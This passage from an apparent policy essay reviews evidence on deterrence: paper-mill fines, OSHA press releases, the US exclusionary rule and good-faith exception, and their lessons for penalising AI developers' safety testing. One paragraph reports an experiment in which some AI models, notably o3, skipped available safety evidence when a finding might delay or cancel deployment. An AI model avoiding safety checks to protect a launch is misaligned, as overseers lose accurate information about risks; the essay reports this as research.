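Shimshack and Ward estimated that one additional fine reduced the chance of a violation across the state by about 64% in the first year after it and about 27% in the second. In an average month slightly more than 2% of mills were in violation, so a 64% reduction would bring the rate below 1%. The other mills improved almost as much as the one that was fined. Their explanation is that managers are unsure how strict their regulator is, and revise their estimate when they see another mill fined.

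Whether a fine was imposed mattered much more than its size. A 10% larger fine reduced violations by only about 1% more. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, which suggests that the certainty of a sanction deters only when the sanction carries a real cost.

The estimate has weaknesses. Only eight of the 23 authorities fined a mill for these pollutants during the period, and the effect of a fine ranged from a 31% reduction to a 75% reduction across states. A regulator that starts to impose fines may also become tougher in ways that aren't in the data, such as making private threats, and the estimate would then overstate the effect of the fine.

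Applied to AI, the finding suggests that a state's first fine against a developer could influence all the other developers, particularly because there are few of them and they watch one another closely. It also implies that leaving violations unpunished weakens deterrence, because managers who see this happen lower their estimate of the risk of being punished. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), a theoretical model of compliance in the drug industry, finds that once an industry has nearly abandoned compliance, restoring it within a given time takes a somewhat larger incentive than maintaining it would have.

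A fine that deters a mill from polluting may not deter an AI developer from cutting corners in safety evaluation. A mill's permit sets a numerical limit on its discharge, which the mill measures every month. An AI developer's safety framework may promise only to test "where appropriate", so a rival that sees the developer fined may not learn which conduct to avoid. The developer may also have more to gain. A modest fine can reasonably deter a mill that saves a little on water treatment, but probably not a developer that stands to gain $210 million.

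### Publicity about workplace safety

Publicity can be a penalty in itself. In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, adopted a common rule for announcing violations. Its regional offices would issue a press release whenever an inspection's penalties reached a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. OSHA did not tell employers about the cutoff.

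Only workplaces with penalties above the cutoff get a press release, but those just above it are much like those just below, which created something close to an experiment. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) compares what happened at neighbouring workplaces in the two cases. After a press release, other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres had 1.7 fewer violations on average, a fall of 73%. They also had fewer serious accidents, which suggests that employers had made real improvements and not just become better at passing inspections.

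The published version, Johnson (2020), estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The working paper conservatively estimated 40 or more. The difference is a reason to treat any single number with caution, but both are large for an agency that, together with its state counterparts, inspected less than 1% of workplaces in 2016.

The improvement occurred only where unions were strong. The most likely explanation, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), is that bad publicity gives workers leverage to make demands, and unions help them use it. Publicity therefore seems to work when someone can use it to impose consequences on the company.

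It isn't clear who would fill this role for an AI developer. Its researchers are hard to replace and could threaten to leave, and large customers could demand proof of testing. But many of the people at risk from a dangerous model are neither employees nor customers. Publicity has failed as a deterrent at least once, when press coverage of Google's missing system card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 did not stop xAI from releasing Grok 4 without a safety report that July. One case can't show that publicity has no effect, and xAI may have cared less about its reputation for safety than other developers do.

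Damage to reputation can also fall on the wrong companies. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that suspicion of German cars cost Volkswagen's German rivals the equivalent of 34.6% of their annual US sales after regulators caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests in 2015. The figure is 23.5% after allowing for customers who switched to them from Volkswagen. If buyers react to AI scandals in the same way, a careful developer will lose business because of a careless one. This gives developers a reason to want their rivals held to account, but it also weakens the reward for being careful.

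### A simulated market for AI evaluation

Dave and colleagues ran a computer simulation in which language models play six fictional AI developers, their investors and a regulator over 40 simulated months. The regulator can request voluntary commitments, order audits and impose sanctions, but the simulation does not test whether sanctions make developers behave more safely.

The researchers assumed the main safety effect of a sanction by having the program multiply a developer's chance of causing a harmful incident by 0.75 while the sanction lasts. A fall in incidents after a sanction would therefore partly reflect that assumption. The language models playing the developers were also not told about the regulator's actions and could learn of them only through effects such as slower research or reduced funding, and a penalty cannot deter a developer that doesn't know about it. The audits could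 not block a release.

When the researchers removed the regulator from the simulation, the effects on market concentration were small or changed direction between runs, and they drew no conclusion. They also outlined, but have not run, a study in which a developer promises a level of safety spending and the regulator later checks and penalises a broken promise. That study would address deterrence much more directly.

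A simulation can show what follows from its assumptions, including consequences its designers didn't expect. The main finding of Dave and colleagues' simulation is that keeping test questions secret brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks but moved them further apart on the other three. They present this as a hypothesis to check against real leaderboards, and say that the simulation does not predict any real market. A simulation of sanctions would have the same limits. It could reveal a loophole in a proposed rule, but the size of the response to a penalty would depend on how language models portray a company's behaviour.

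### When a penalty discourages testing

Overdeterrence occurs when fear of a penalty stops people from doing useful, lawful things. For AI developers, testing is the activity most at risk. A test can reveal that a model is dangerous, and if that finding could lead to a penalty, a developer may prefer not to run the test.

Suppose that the skipped test in the earlier example takes 7 days and has a 20% chance of revealing a dangerous ability, which the developer would then need 60 days to make safe. On average, testing would delay the developer by 7 days plus 20% of 60, or 19 days. An 18-day halt for skipping the test would no longer deter the developer, even if it were certain to be caught. If the law also fined the developer for having built a model with the dangerous ability, and in practice only tests revealed such abilities, the incentive to skip the test would grow.

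The 60 days of safety work are a precaution, and removing them would defeat the purpose of testing, so the penalty for not looking for dangers has to outweigh them. Real developers also have other reasons to look. They may want to avoid causing harm, and a danger they miss may do them more damage when it surfaces after release.

Liability can also discourage companies from keeping written records of danger. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that where the law does not require documentation, developers in safety-critical fields have a perverse incentive to suppress evidence of danger. It notes that companies have sometimes lost in court because their employees put a risk in writing, and cites Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company, the case about the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the same problem in cyber insurance, where companies bury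 the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Neither work measures how often AI developers do this, but the incentive isn't specific to cars or cyberattacks, so it probably affects AI developers too.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) offers a small illustration from an experiment with AI models. Four models could inspect safety evidence before making a deployment decision. When inspection was free and created no obligations, all four always looked. The researchers then told the models that a finding would oblige them to fix the problem and might delay or cancel the deployment. OpenAI's o3 looked only 40% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 looked 90% of the time, while the other two still always looked. When the researchers removed the threat of cancellation but kept the duty to fix the problem, o3 looked 86% of the time.

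Charging the models for inspection had a larger effect, reducing the rates to between 18% and 72%. These results are about AI models, and a company with lawyers, investors and a reputation may act differently. Still, they fit the idea that the cost of inspection and the threat to a launch both discourage looking for problems.

Governments can reduce the cost of testing. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* suggests that if safety testing becomes too burdensome, technology companies may accept fines as an ordinary business expense. It proposes rewards such as priority review vouchers, which let a drug company have a product reviewed sooner. Such a voucher would be worth little to an AI developer in a country where releases don't need a regulator's approval. Faster access to government testers might be a closer equivalent.

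### Bad results and bad testing

A developer can be penalised for bad results, when its model turns out to be dangerous or causes harm, or for bad testing, when it skipped a required test, ran it carelessly or misreported what it found. A penalty based only on harm would be the same for two developers whose models later helped an attacker, even if one had run every test that experts knew how to run and published the results while the other had run none.

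There is a good argument for penalising harm, because it gives developers a reason to invent better tests than the rules require and spares the regulator from judging whether a test was good enough. Penalties deter least, though, when harms are rare, delayed and larger than the developer's assets, and the worst harms may be all three. A regulator can punish bad testing before anyone is hurt, but a developer penalised only for bad testing may run whatever tests satisfy the regulator and learn little from them.

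The paper mills faced both kinds of penalty. A mill could be fined for discharging too much, and employees who deliberately falsified its reports risked criminal punishment, including jail. The mills reported many of their own violations. To check whether these reports were honest, Shimshack and Ward looked at whether reported pollution rose in months when an inspector was present, as it would if mills normally understated it. They found no significant difference. The check isn't conclusive, because inspectors had to discuss their plans with managers beforehand, so a mill could have cleaned up for the visit.

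For AI developers, the equivalent would be a duty to test and keep records, with a heavier penalty for concealing a dangerous result than for finding one. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested going further and creating safe harbours, which would legally protect those who disclose a risk before they have a way to reduce it. However, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against blanket immunity for companies certified as complying with a standard, since this would remove their reason to do more than the standard requires. A narrower safe harbour could protect a developer from punishment for the finding it disclosed, but leave it liable if it released the model without dealing with the danger.

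## Does excluding illegally obtained evidence change how police behave?

US federal courts have refused to admit illegally seized evidence at criminal trials since 1914, and state courts have had to do the same since 1961. There is good evidence that this exclusionary rule led police departments to train officers in search law and to apply for more warrants. The evidence that individual officers made fewer illegal searches is weaker, and some officers seem to have responded by lying about how they found evidence.

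A fine penalises breaking a rule, whereas exclusion takes away the gain from breaking it. If an officer illegally searches a man and finds heroin, prosecutors can't use the heroin to prove his guilt, but the police are usually no worse off than if they had obeyed the law and never found it. Exclusion is therefore like a remedy that only requires an AI developer to run the safety test it skipped. Police lose more when they could have found the same evidence lawfully, because exclusion then deprives them of a conviction they could have obtained. The rule is therefore likely to do more to make police apply for warrants than to make them give up searches that no judge would authorise.

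### From Weeks to Mapp

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, but it doesn't specify what courts should do with evidence from an illegal search. In 1904 the Supreme Court held that courts need not ask how the police obtained it. Ten years later the Court changed course in *Weeks v. United States*. Local police and a federal marshal had taken papers without a warrant from the home of Weeks, who was accused of running a lottery by mail. The Court barred federal prosecutors from using what the marshal had seized, but the ruling did not cover the local police. *Comparative Analysis of Fourth Amendment Protections* (Jubera, 1991) recounts the case in detail.

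States could then decide for themselves whether to exclude illegally obtained evidence. *Is the Exclusionary Rule in Failing Health?* (Canon, 1974) reports that about twenty adopted the rule during the 1920s, often to soften the enforcement of Prohibition. Others rejected it, agreeing with the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo, who asked in 1926 whether the criminal was "to go free because the constable has blundered". In *Wolf v. Colorado* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment bound the states but let them choose how to enforce it. *Mapp v. Ohio* ended that choice in June 1961, and about half the states had to start excluding evidence that their courts had always accepted.

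### How a suppression hearing works

A defendant who thinks a search was illegal files a motion to suppress, which asks the judge to exclude what the police found. At the hearing, the officer usually describes the search and the defence can question that account. The judge then decides whether the search was lawful. In a drugs or weapons case, the officer and the defendant may be the only witnesses, so the ruling can depend on which of them the judge believes.

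If the judge grants a motion to suppress evidence, prosecutors may continue with whatever evidence they have left, but in a possession case they often have none. Oaks found in *Studying the Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure* (1970) that every Chicago defendant in his sample who won such a motion had the charges dismissed. In Washington, DC, about half of the felony cases ended that way.

Motions to suppress evidence are common for only a few types of crime. More than half of the motions Oaks counted in the two cities concerned narcotics or weapons, and another quarter of those in Chicago concerned gambling. These cases depend on physical evidence, whereas assault cases usually depend on what witnesses saw. Any effect of the rule on police should therefore be strongest in the small part of their work that involves these crimes.

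The hearing has no direct consequence for the officer. Oaks looked for a police agency that disciplined individual officers when courts excluded their evidence, and could not find one.

### How deterrence became the official purpose

Judges originally gave two main reasons for the rule. One was the moral argument that a court that uses evidence from an illegal search takes part in the illegality. The other was that exclusion would discourage illegal searches. The majority opinion in *Mapp* relied on both.

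Deterrence, the second reason, gradually displaced the first. In 1960 the Court wrote that the rule's purpose "is to deter", by removing the incentive to ignore the Constitution. In 1965 it declined to apply *Mapp* to convictions that were already final, because releasing those prisoners could not prevent searches that had already happened. *The 'New' Exclusionary Rule Debate* (Dripps, 2010) explains that a majority had adopted a purely deterrent view by 1974. Under that view, judges should exclude evidence only where the deterrent benefit justifies losing it, which later allowed the Court to create exceptions for honest mistakes.

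The deterrent argument, unlike the moral one, depends on whether the rule changes how police behave, which hardly anyone had tested. Oaks pointed out that the justices had first admitted they did not know the rule's effect and later asserted that experience had proved it, without citing any substantial evidence in between. In 1971, Chief Justice Warren Burger used this lack of evidence to argue against the rule, demanding a clear demonstration that it worked.

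### Why the effect is hard to measure

An officer who searches someone illegally and finds nothing normally lets the person go, so there is no trial and no motion to exclude evidence for a researcher to count. Suppose police in one city make 1,000 illegal searches a year and find drugs in 200 of them. The exclusionary rule then makes officers more selective, and they make 500 illegal searches but still find drugs in 200. Illegal searches have halved, but the courts receive the same 200 cases. The number of motions could even rise if more defendants have lawyers who know how to file them.

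Researchers also lack a good comparison group. Before 1961 they could compare states with and without the exclusionary rule, but the states that had chosen it may have differed in other ways, such as how much their judges already distrusted the police. After 1961 every state had it. Oaks suggested comparing American cities with Toronto, where courts admitted illegally seized evidence. But he believed Toronto's police also faced serious internal discipline and a real prospect of damages suits, so a difference between the cities would not show the effect of exclusion alone.

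The definition of an illegal search was also changing. *Mapp* required courts to exclude the results of illegal searches but did not define which searches were illegal, and the Supreme Court settled that case by case over the following decade. Canon argued that some practices police could defend in 1962 were plainly unlawful by 1972. A steady count of illegal searches over those years could therefore hide a large improvement. He also thought researchers had looked too soon, because police habits change slowly. Anyone who had measured school desegregation in 1956, two years after the Supreme Court ordered it, would have judged that policy a failure.

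Watching the police directly avoids some of these problems. The sociologists Donald Black and Albert Reiss did so in Boston, Chicago and Washington in the mid-1960s, and found that officers made searches in about a fifth of their encounters with citizens. Black and Reiss did not judge whether the searches were legal.

### Arrests before and after Mapp

Oaks, a law professor at the University of Chicago, reasoned that if police had relied on illegal searches and then stopped making them, arrests for crimes that depend on physical evidence should have fallen. He examined twelve years of records from Cincinnati, where the police kept unusually thorough statistics and courts had admitted illegally seized evidence until *Mapp*. Arrests for narcotics and weapons offences showed no change that he could connect with the decision, and neither did seizures of guns, knives and narcotics in the eighteen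 months after it.

Gambling convictions did fall, from an average of 771 a year in the five years before *Mapp* to 308 in the six years after. But the number of gambling raids had begun to fall in 1959, two years before the decision, and kept falling at a steady pace. Oaks concluded that his evidence neither established nor refuted a deterrent effect. He still recommended abolishing the rule for searches once an effective way to sue for damages could replace it. Critics of the rule cited his article widely, often claiming more than his data supported.

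Canon, a political scientist at the University of Kentucky, collected similar figures for 14 cities that did not have the rule before 1961. Five cities, including Cincinnati, showed little response to it. Baltimore, Buffalo, Philadelphia and perhaps Akron showed a marked response, and the other five showed changes for some crimes but not others. Gambling arrests fell in 11 of the 14, which Canon thought was unlikely to be a coincidence of local policy.

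Canon's most dramatic case was Baltimore, where arrests for weapons offences fell from 1,559 in 1960 to 936 in 1961 and narcotics arrests fell from 502 to 221. Canon wrote that it would be hard to attribute most of this to anything but the exclusionary rule. But narcotics arrests must have slowed before the Court decided *Mapp* in the second half of June 1961, because at the 1960 rate Baltimore's police would already have made more than 221 by then. Whatever slowed them may also have affected arrests for the other crimes.

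Canon claimed only that these figures do not support the conclusion that the rule had no effect, which is fair. Arrest totals are a poor measure of illegal searching anyway, because they mix lawful and unlawful police work and change with crime and local priorities.

### Suppression motions in Chicago

The rule's critics got their most striking numbers from Chicago. Oaks found that on twelve sample days in 1969, about 45% of gambling defendants there had their cases dismissed after a judge suppressed the evidence, as did 33% of narcotics defendants and 24% of those charged with carrying a concealed weapon. Even if the rule deterred some illegal searches, police were evidently still conducting many.

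Spiotto (1973), in *Search and Seizure*, found that defendants filed motions to suppress evidence in a growing share of narcotics and gun cases between 1950 and 1970. He argued that this share should have fallen if police were learning to search legally. In his view, police weren't learning because courts and prosecutors seldom told them why they had lost a case.

This argument has two serious weaknesses. Motions can increase because defendants have better lawyers or courts have tightened the law, even while police conduct improves. And Illinois courts had applied the rule since the 1920s, so Spiotto's figures include no period without it and can't show what Chicago's police would have done in its absence.

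Chicago was also unusual. Its prosecutors did not screen cases before the first hearing, so weak ones reached a judge, while prosecutors in Washington, DC dropped many of theirs in advance. Oaks found about two and a half times as many motions to suppress evidence per arrest in Chicago as in Washington. Canon asked prosecutors and public defenders in other cities how often judges granted such motions. In three-fifths of the 65 cities that answered, the estimate was 10% or less, and it was above half in only one. Spiotto's figure for Chicago in 1969 was 87%. Canon's numbers are impressions rather than counts, and a low success rate could reflect judges' hostility to the rule as well as lawful searching, but the numbers are enough to show that Chicago's results should not be generalised to other cities.

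### Warrants and training

The clearest change after *Mapp* was in the use of search warrants. Another political scientist, Michael Ban, went through police records in Boston and Cincinnati, and Canon reprinted his counts:

| Period | Cincinnati | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 3 | 176 |
| 1959 | 0 | 186 |
| 1960 | 7 | 267 |
| January–May 1961 | 3 | 150 |
| June–December 1961 | 25 | 538 |
| 1962 | 38 | 834 |
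| 1963 | 100 | 940 |
| 1964 | 113 | 574 |
| 1965 | 89 | 560 |

The timing is much more convincing for warrants than for arrests. Boston's police obtained 30 warrants a month in the first five months of 1961 and 77 a month in the rest of the year. New York's police had rarely used warrants before *Mapp*, but obtained almost 18,000 in about five years after it.

The increase continued into the 1970s. Police in Detroit obtained 45 warrants through the local prosecutor in 1968 and 1,657 in 1972. By 1973, the 80 large cities that answered Canon's survey averaged 440 warrants a year. Canon asked officials why warrants had increased since the late 1960s, and on average they attributed 55% of the rise to growing drug crime and 24% to court rulings. He pointed out that drug crime explains why police searched more, but not why they got a warrant first.

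Written policies changed as well. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled in *Chimel v. California* that police making an arrest could search only the area within the suspect's immediate control. The share of departments that limited searches of premises in this way rose from 28% in 1967–68 to 85% about five years later. When Canon asked departments why they had changed their policies, all those that gave a reason mentioned the courts. But fewer than half of the departments he approached replied, and those that did may have been more law-abiding. Officers also may not always have followed the written policies.

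Training followed the same pattern. Bandes (2018) describes how New York's police commissioner had to retrain the whole department after *Mapp*, and suggests that officers had received no training in search law until then. In a 1963 survey of police chiefs, prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers, 87% of those in states that *Mapp* had forced to adopt the rule reported more police education about legal searches since 1960, compared with 77% in states that already had it. The small gap suggests that publicity about the case affected departments everywhere.

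More warrants do not necessarily mean fewer illegal searches, because police could have obtained warrants for some searches and carried out the rest as before. Canon concluded only that a larger proportion of searches now followed the rules. Even that was doubtful in Cincinnati, where 100 warrants a year was still very few for a large city.

### False testimony

Some of the best evidence that the rule changed police behaviour is also evidence that it encouraged perjury. Columbia University law students compared New York officers' accounts of finding drugs in minor narcotics cases during a six-month period before *Mapp* and the same months a year later. When officers find drugs hidden on a suspect, they have often searched first and found grounds afterwards. But if the suspect drops the drugs on the pavement, an officer can lawfully pick them up and make an arrest.

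Uniformed officers made about as many of these arrests after *Mapp* as before. The share in which they reported finding drugs hidden on the person fell from 31% to 9%, while the share in which they said the suspect had dropped the drugs or was holding them in plain view rose from 28% to 40%. Suspects were unlikely to have changed their behavior that much in a year. The students concluded that uniformed officers were inventing lawful grounds for their searches, and lawyers began to call these "dropsy" cases.

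Part of the change may have come from officers adapting their tactics to the rule rather than lying. Police and prosecutors told Oaks that officers had learned to rush at suspects, hoping they would panic and throw away their drugs, which would make the seizure legal. The arrest reports don't show which officers did this and which lied.

In the city's specialist Narcotics Bureau, by contrast, arrests fell by half, from 1,468 to 726. Arrests involving drugs hidden on the person fell from about 500 before *Mapp* to about 20 afterwards. The number of "dropped" arrests stayed roughly constant, so most of the missing arrests did not reappear under a false description. This small unit, which its commanders could retrain quickly, seems to have made fewer illegal searches, although the fall in arrests could have had other causes.

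Officers can also lie more easily in some places than in others. Sarah Barlow, one of the researchers on the New York project, inferred from the same reports that illegal searches of homes had declined more than illegal searches on the street, where there are fewer fixed facts to contradict an officer. But judges heard implausible stories about homes too. One said that if he believed the police, he would have to think that nearly everyone in a ghetto apartment always kept the doors open.

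### A rise in crime

If police give up illegal searches and use less effective methods instead, crime may rise. Atkins and Rubin (2003), in *Effects of Criminal Procedure on Crime Rates*, tested this by comparing the 24 states that *Mapp* forced to adopt the rule with the 24 that already had it. They estimated that the decision increased crime by 3% (larceny) to 30% (assault), with most of the effect in smaller cities. They interpreted the rise as a sign that officers had replaced searches with other methods.

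The comparison group is an advantage over studies of a single city, since national trends in the 1960s should have affected both sets of states. If the result is right, it is indirect evidence that the rule deterred searches. But the study measures crime, not police conduct, and anything else that pushed crime up faster in the newly bound states would produce the same pattern. The assault figure is particularly hard to explain, because motions to suppress were rare in assault cases in both cities that Oaks studied, so the effect there should have been among the smallest. Fewer searches might have left more weapons on the street, but a 30% increase is a lot to attribute to that.

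### Traffic stops in Washington State

More recent research uses a change in Washington State's law on pretextual stops, in which an officer uses a minor traffic violation as an excuse to investigate something else. The US Supreme Court permitted such stops in 1996. Washington's supreme court banned them under the state constitution in 1999, then loosened the ban in 2012 by allowing stops with mixed motives.

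Rushin and Edwards (2021), in *An Empirical Assessment of Pretextual Stops and Racial Profiling*, analysed 8,257,527 stops by the Washington State Patrol between 2008 and 2015. After the 2012 decision, stops and searches of nonwhite drivers rose relative to those of white drivers. Most of the increase in stops came during daylight, when officers can more easily see a driver's race.

Asirvatham and Frakes (2022), in *Are Constitutional Rights Enough?*, studied the same legal change with more than 7 million stops and reached the opposite conclusion, that it had little or no effect on the gap between white and nonwhite drivers. Washington had legalised recreational marijuana at about the same time, which could have changed whom officers chose to stop, and they designed their analysis to separate the two events. That is a reason to take their result seriously, but legalisation doesn't obviously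 explain why an increase would be concentrated in daylight, so the disagreement is not settled.

Both studies provide only indirect evidence about exclusion, because they test a change in which stops are legal, not a change in the remedy. Washington's courts could exclude evidence from an illegal stop both before and after 2012. If officers stopped more nonwhite drivers after the ban was loosened, the threat of exclusion had probably been restraining them. If they did not, one possible explanation is that the threat had been too weak to matter. Asirvatham and Frakes favour this explanation, since an officer deciding whether to pull someone over may give little thought to the remote chance that a judge will later suppress evidence.

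### Convictions lost

The measured share of cases lost because of the exclusionary rule is small, although critics have often said the rule frees large numbers of guilty people. *Societal Costs of the Exclusionary Rule Revisited* (Nardulli, 1987) examined 2,759 criminal cases in Chicago from 1983 and 1984 and found that 1.77% were lost because of the rule. Nardulli's earlier work on medium-sized counties found 0.69%. Most of the lost cases involved offences the courts did not regard as serious, and many of the defendants had already spent time in jail.

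This is far below the 33% of narcotics defendants whose cases failed in Oaks's Chicago sample, mainly because Oaks studied the courts and crimes where suppression was most common. In general, most of the cases lost to suppression are drug cases. According to Bandes, a 1983 study by Thomas Davies found that courts excluded very little evidence in violent crime cases.

Court records omit cases that police and prosecutors abandon before a hearing. About a fifth of the prosecutors who answered Canon's survey dropped charges "somewhat frequently" or "very frequently" because of an illegal search. The records also omit crimes that go unsolved because police obeyed the law. Dripps objects to counting these unsolved crimes as a harm of the exclusionary rule, since police who respected the Fourth Amendment would not have found the evidence, and any remedy that worked would have the same result. In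 his view, the rule causes a separate harm only if it deters police from legal searches, and he finds no sign that this happens much.

### Departments and individual officers

The evidence is strongest for effects on organisations. Police departments rewrote policies, trained officers and obtained warrants, and in several cities they did so soon after a court decision. A department has reasons to care about lost cases, and it can teach every officer the lesson from one case. Some departments chose not to change. Ban found officials in Boston and Cincinnati equally hostile to the exclusionary rule, but thought Cincinnati's tight-knit political machine made it easier for police and judges there to ignore the rule.

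The incentive is much weaker for an individual officer, because the hearing may take place months after the search and the loss falls mainly on the prosecutor. Burger also argued that police officers have neither the time nor the training to follow appeal court rulings on searches. Heffernan and Lovely (1991) tested this in *Evaluating the Fourth Amendment Exclusionary Rule*, using a questionnaire in four police departments in the northeastern United States. Even extensively trained officers were wrong about a quarter of the time when asked whether an action was lawful, compared with half the time for someone guessing.

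Some officers also said that, in at least one of the situations described, they would go ahead with a search they believed to be illegal. Answers to a questionnaire may not match behaviour, but officers have little reason to exaggerate their willingness to break the law. The exclusionary rule can address mistakes by prompting better training, and deliberate breaches by denying police the evidence. Heffernan and Lovely recommended adding direct sanctions against officers, but still regarded exclusion as the least undesirable remedy for violations that are not egregious.

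Orfield (1987), in *The Exclusionary Rule and Deterrence*, returned to Chicago to interview narcotics officers. They said they had learned from cases in which judges suppressed their evidence, and that they used warrants more as a result. This is hard to reconcile with Spiotto's picture of a police force that never heard back from the courts. They also acknowledged that officers sometimes lied at suppression hearings. These are the officers' own accounts, and narcotics officers have far more experience of such hearings than patrol officers do. The interviews show that exclusion can change how individual officers behave when they care about convictions and regularly see the results in court.

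Excluding evidence has much less influence on police when they don't want a conviction. In 1950, 77% of gambling defendants in one Chicago court moved to suppress the evidence, and judges granted 99% of the motions. The law students who collected those figures suspected that police were using raids to harass gamblers and did not mind losing the cases. Cincinnati's police kept a category in their property records for things they had confiscated with no intention of using them as evidence. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who spent more than a year observing police in Oakland, California, found that officers ignored legal limits when a successful prosecution was not a major concern. They could still take away a suspect's drugs, make him pay for bail or keep him in jail overnight, and excluding the evidence later would not undo any of that.

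## What happens when good-faith mistakes are excused?

Under the good-faith exception, which the Supreme Court created in 1984, courts admit illegally obtained evidence if the police reasonably relied on a warrant, statute, precedent or record that proved defective. A study of seven cities found almost no change in how police used warrants during the exception's first year. Later research found that courts apply the exception in about one in eight rulings on suppression, and much more often after the Supreme Court restricts a surveillance method that police already use. No one yet knows whether the exception leads police to make more illegal searches.

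AI developers will often have a similar excuse, because test methods go out of date quickly and a competent team may not realise that a method has stopped working. California's SB 53 already excuses some honest mistakes.

### From Leon to Davis

*The Reality of the Good Faith Exception* (Tokson and Gentithes, 2025) traces the exception through five main cases. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), officers searched several homes and cars under a warrant that a magistrate had issued even though the application did not show probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The Court admitted the drugs they found because the officers had reasonably trusted the magistrate. *Illinois v. Krull* (1987) extended the exception to police who relied on a statute that a federal court later struck down. The statute allowed inspections of car-parts dealers without a warrant.

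In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995) and *Herring v. United States* (2009), police made arrests on warrants that were no longer valid but still appeared in official records. The error came from a court clerk's office in *Evans* and from a neighbouring county's police records in *Herring*. In *Herring*, the Supreme Court limited the exclusion of evidence to cases of deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct and, in some circumstances, recurring or systemic negligence. In *Davis v. United States* (2011), officers had searched a car after handcuffing its occupants, as binding precedent then allowed. The Court rejected that precedent while Davis's appeal was pending, but still admitted the evidence.

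The good-faith exception to the exclusionary rule applies only if a reasonable officer would have relied on the warrant or other authority, so an officer's sincere belief is not enough. Police also lose its protection if they lied to the magistrate or were reckless about the truth.

In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), the Supreme Court applied a separate exception, called attenuation, for evidence only weakly connected to the illegal act. A detective stopped Edward Strieff without legal grounds as he left a house that police suspected of drug dealing. A records check showed an outstanding warrant for a traffic offence, so the detective arrested him, searched him and found methamphetamine. The Court admitted the drugs by five votes to three. The majority reasoned that the valid warrant broke the connection with the illegal stop, and that the detective had been at most negligent.

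Justice Elena Kagan argued in her dissent in Utah v. Strieff that the ruling gives police a reason to make illegal stops. Before the ruling, an officer without grounds for a stop would have expected to lose any evidence he found, and might have decided against making the stop. Now he can use the evidence if the person turns out to have an outstanding warrant, as millions of Americans do. Her argument applies to any excuse that people can count on in advance, including one meant only for honest mistakes.

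### Seven cities before and after Leon

Justice Harry Blackmun voted with the majority in *Leon* but wrote that the Court would have to reconsider if the exception materially changed how well police obeyed the Fourth Amendment. Critics predicted that it would, because officers would fill weak applications with stock phrases and take them to lenient magistrates. An earlier study by the National Center for State Courts gave some grounds for this concern. Magistrates in the seven cities it examined spent a median of two minutes and twelve seconds on each application, and 11.4% saw their role as giving formal approval to whatever the police thought reasonable.

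Uchida, Bynum and colleagues, in *Acting in Good Faith* (1988), returned to the same seven cities, which they did not name. They collected every search warrant application from January to March 1984, a few months before *Leon*, and from the same months of 1985. They followed all 2,115 applications through the courts and interviewed 187 police officers, prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers. They also telephoned police and prosecutors in 30 other randomly chosen cities.

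State courts did not have to adopt the exception, because they can interpret their own constitutions more strictly. This table shows where each city stood when the researchers collected their data:

| City | Had the state's highest court adopted *Leon*? | Change in warrants, 1984 to 1985 | Defendants who had evidence suppressed, 1984 and 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border City | Yes | Up 50% | 0 and 0 |
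| Hill City | Yes | Almost none | 0 and 0 |
| Mountain City | Undecided, but a statute created a similar exception | Up | 0 and 0 |
| River City | Undecided | Almost none | 3 and 3 |
| Harbor City | Undecided | Almost none | 0 and 1 |
| Plains City | No, and unlikely to | Up 40% | 2 and 2 |
| Forest City | No, and unlikely to | Down 8% | 2 and 0 |

The changes in warrant numbers do not appear to result from the good-faith exception. Border City's increase came after its police set up new narcotics teams in mid-1984. Plains City's police department had been encouraging officers to get warrants since 1981. Officers were about as likely as before to check what confidential informants told them, and police in all 37 cities reported no change in the steps for getting a warrant.

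Uchida and colleagues couldn't tell whether officers had become more selective about magistrates. Detectives admitted that they knew which judges were easy, and some went to them for quick approval. Others took important cases to the strictest judge because they wanted convictions that would hold up.

The researchers' main caveats were that police might not yet have adjusted so soon after *Leon*, and that any increase in warrants could have come from *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), in which the Supreme Court had recently made it easier to show probable cause. To allow for slow effects, they held their interviews one to two years after *Leon* and followed some cases into September 1986. Even so, many officers knew little about *Leon*, and only about a third of the police they telephoned were very familiar with it.

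The data also limit what the study can show. Only Border City and Hill City were clearly in a state that had adopted *Leon*, so most of the sample had not yet experienced the change. Judges had also rarely excluded evidence that police obtained with a warrant. Seven of 668 defendants in the 1984 cases had evidence suppressed, compared with six of 642 in 1985. Since suppression had affected only about 1% of defendants before the exception, it is unsurprising that police behaved much as before.

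The study is therefore good evidence that excusing mistakes does little where penalties were already rare. It provides less evidence about searches without a warrant. Police and prosecutors told the researchers that most lost cases came from those searches, and they expected the exception to matter much more if the Court extended it to them, as *Krull* and later cases partly did.

There were small signs of change among prosecutors. Some said they felt more confident about accepting cases that they would previously have declined.

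### How often courts apply the exception

Tokson and Gentithes collected every available federal and state decision from July 2015, July 2018 and July 2021 that mentioned the Fourth Amendment or a motion to suppress. Of these 5,531 cases, 1,161 contained a substantive ruling on whether to suppress evidence under the Fourth Amendment. Judges applied the good-faith exception in 147 of those 1,161 cases, or 12.7%.

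| Group of decisions | Rulings | Exception applied |
|---|---|---|
| All courts | 1,161 | 12.7% |
| Federal courts | 567 | 21.7% |
| State courts | 594 | 4.0% |

Some states reject the exception under their own constitutions, which may make their judges reluctant to use it. Federal investigators also tend to use newer surveillance technology, where the law is less certain. The overall rate rose from 9.6% in July 2015 to 15.8% in July 2018 and was 13.6% in July 2021, but three months of data are not enough to establish a trend.

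Police had relied on a warrant in 115 of the 147 cases, a statute in 15, a precedent in 12 and a mistaken record in five.

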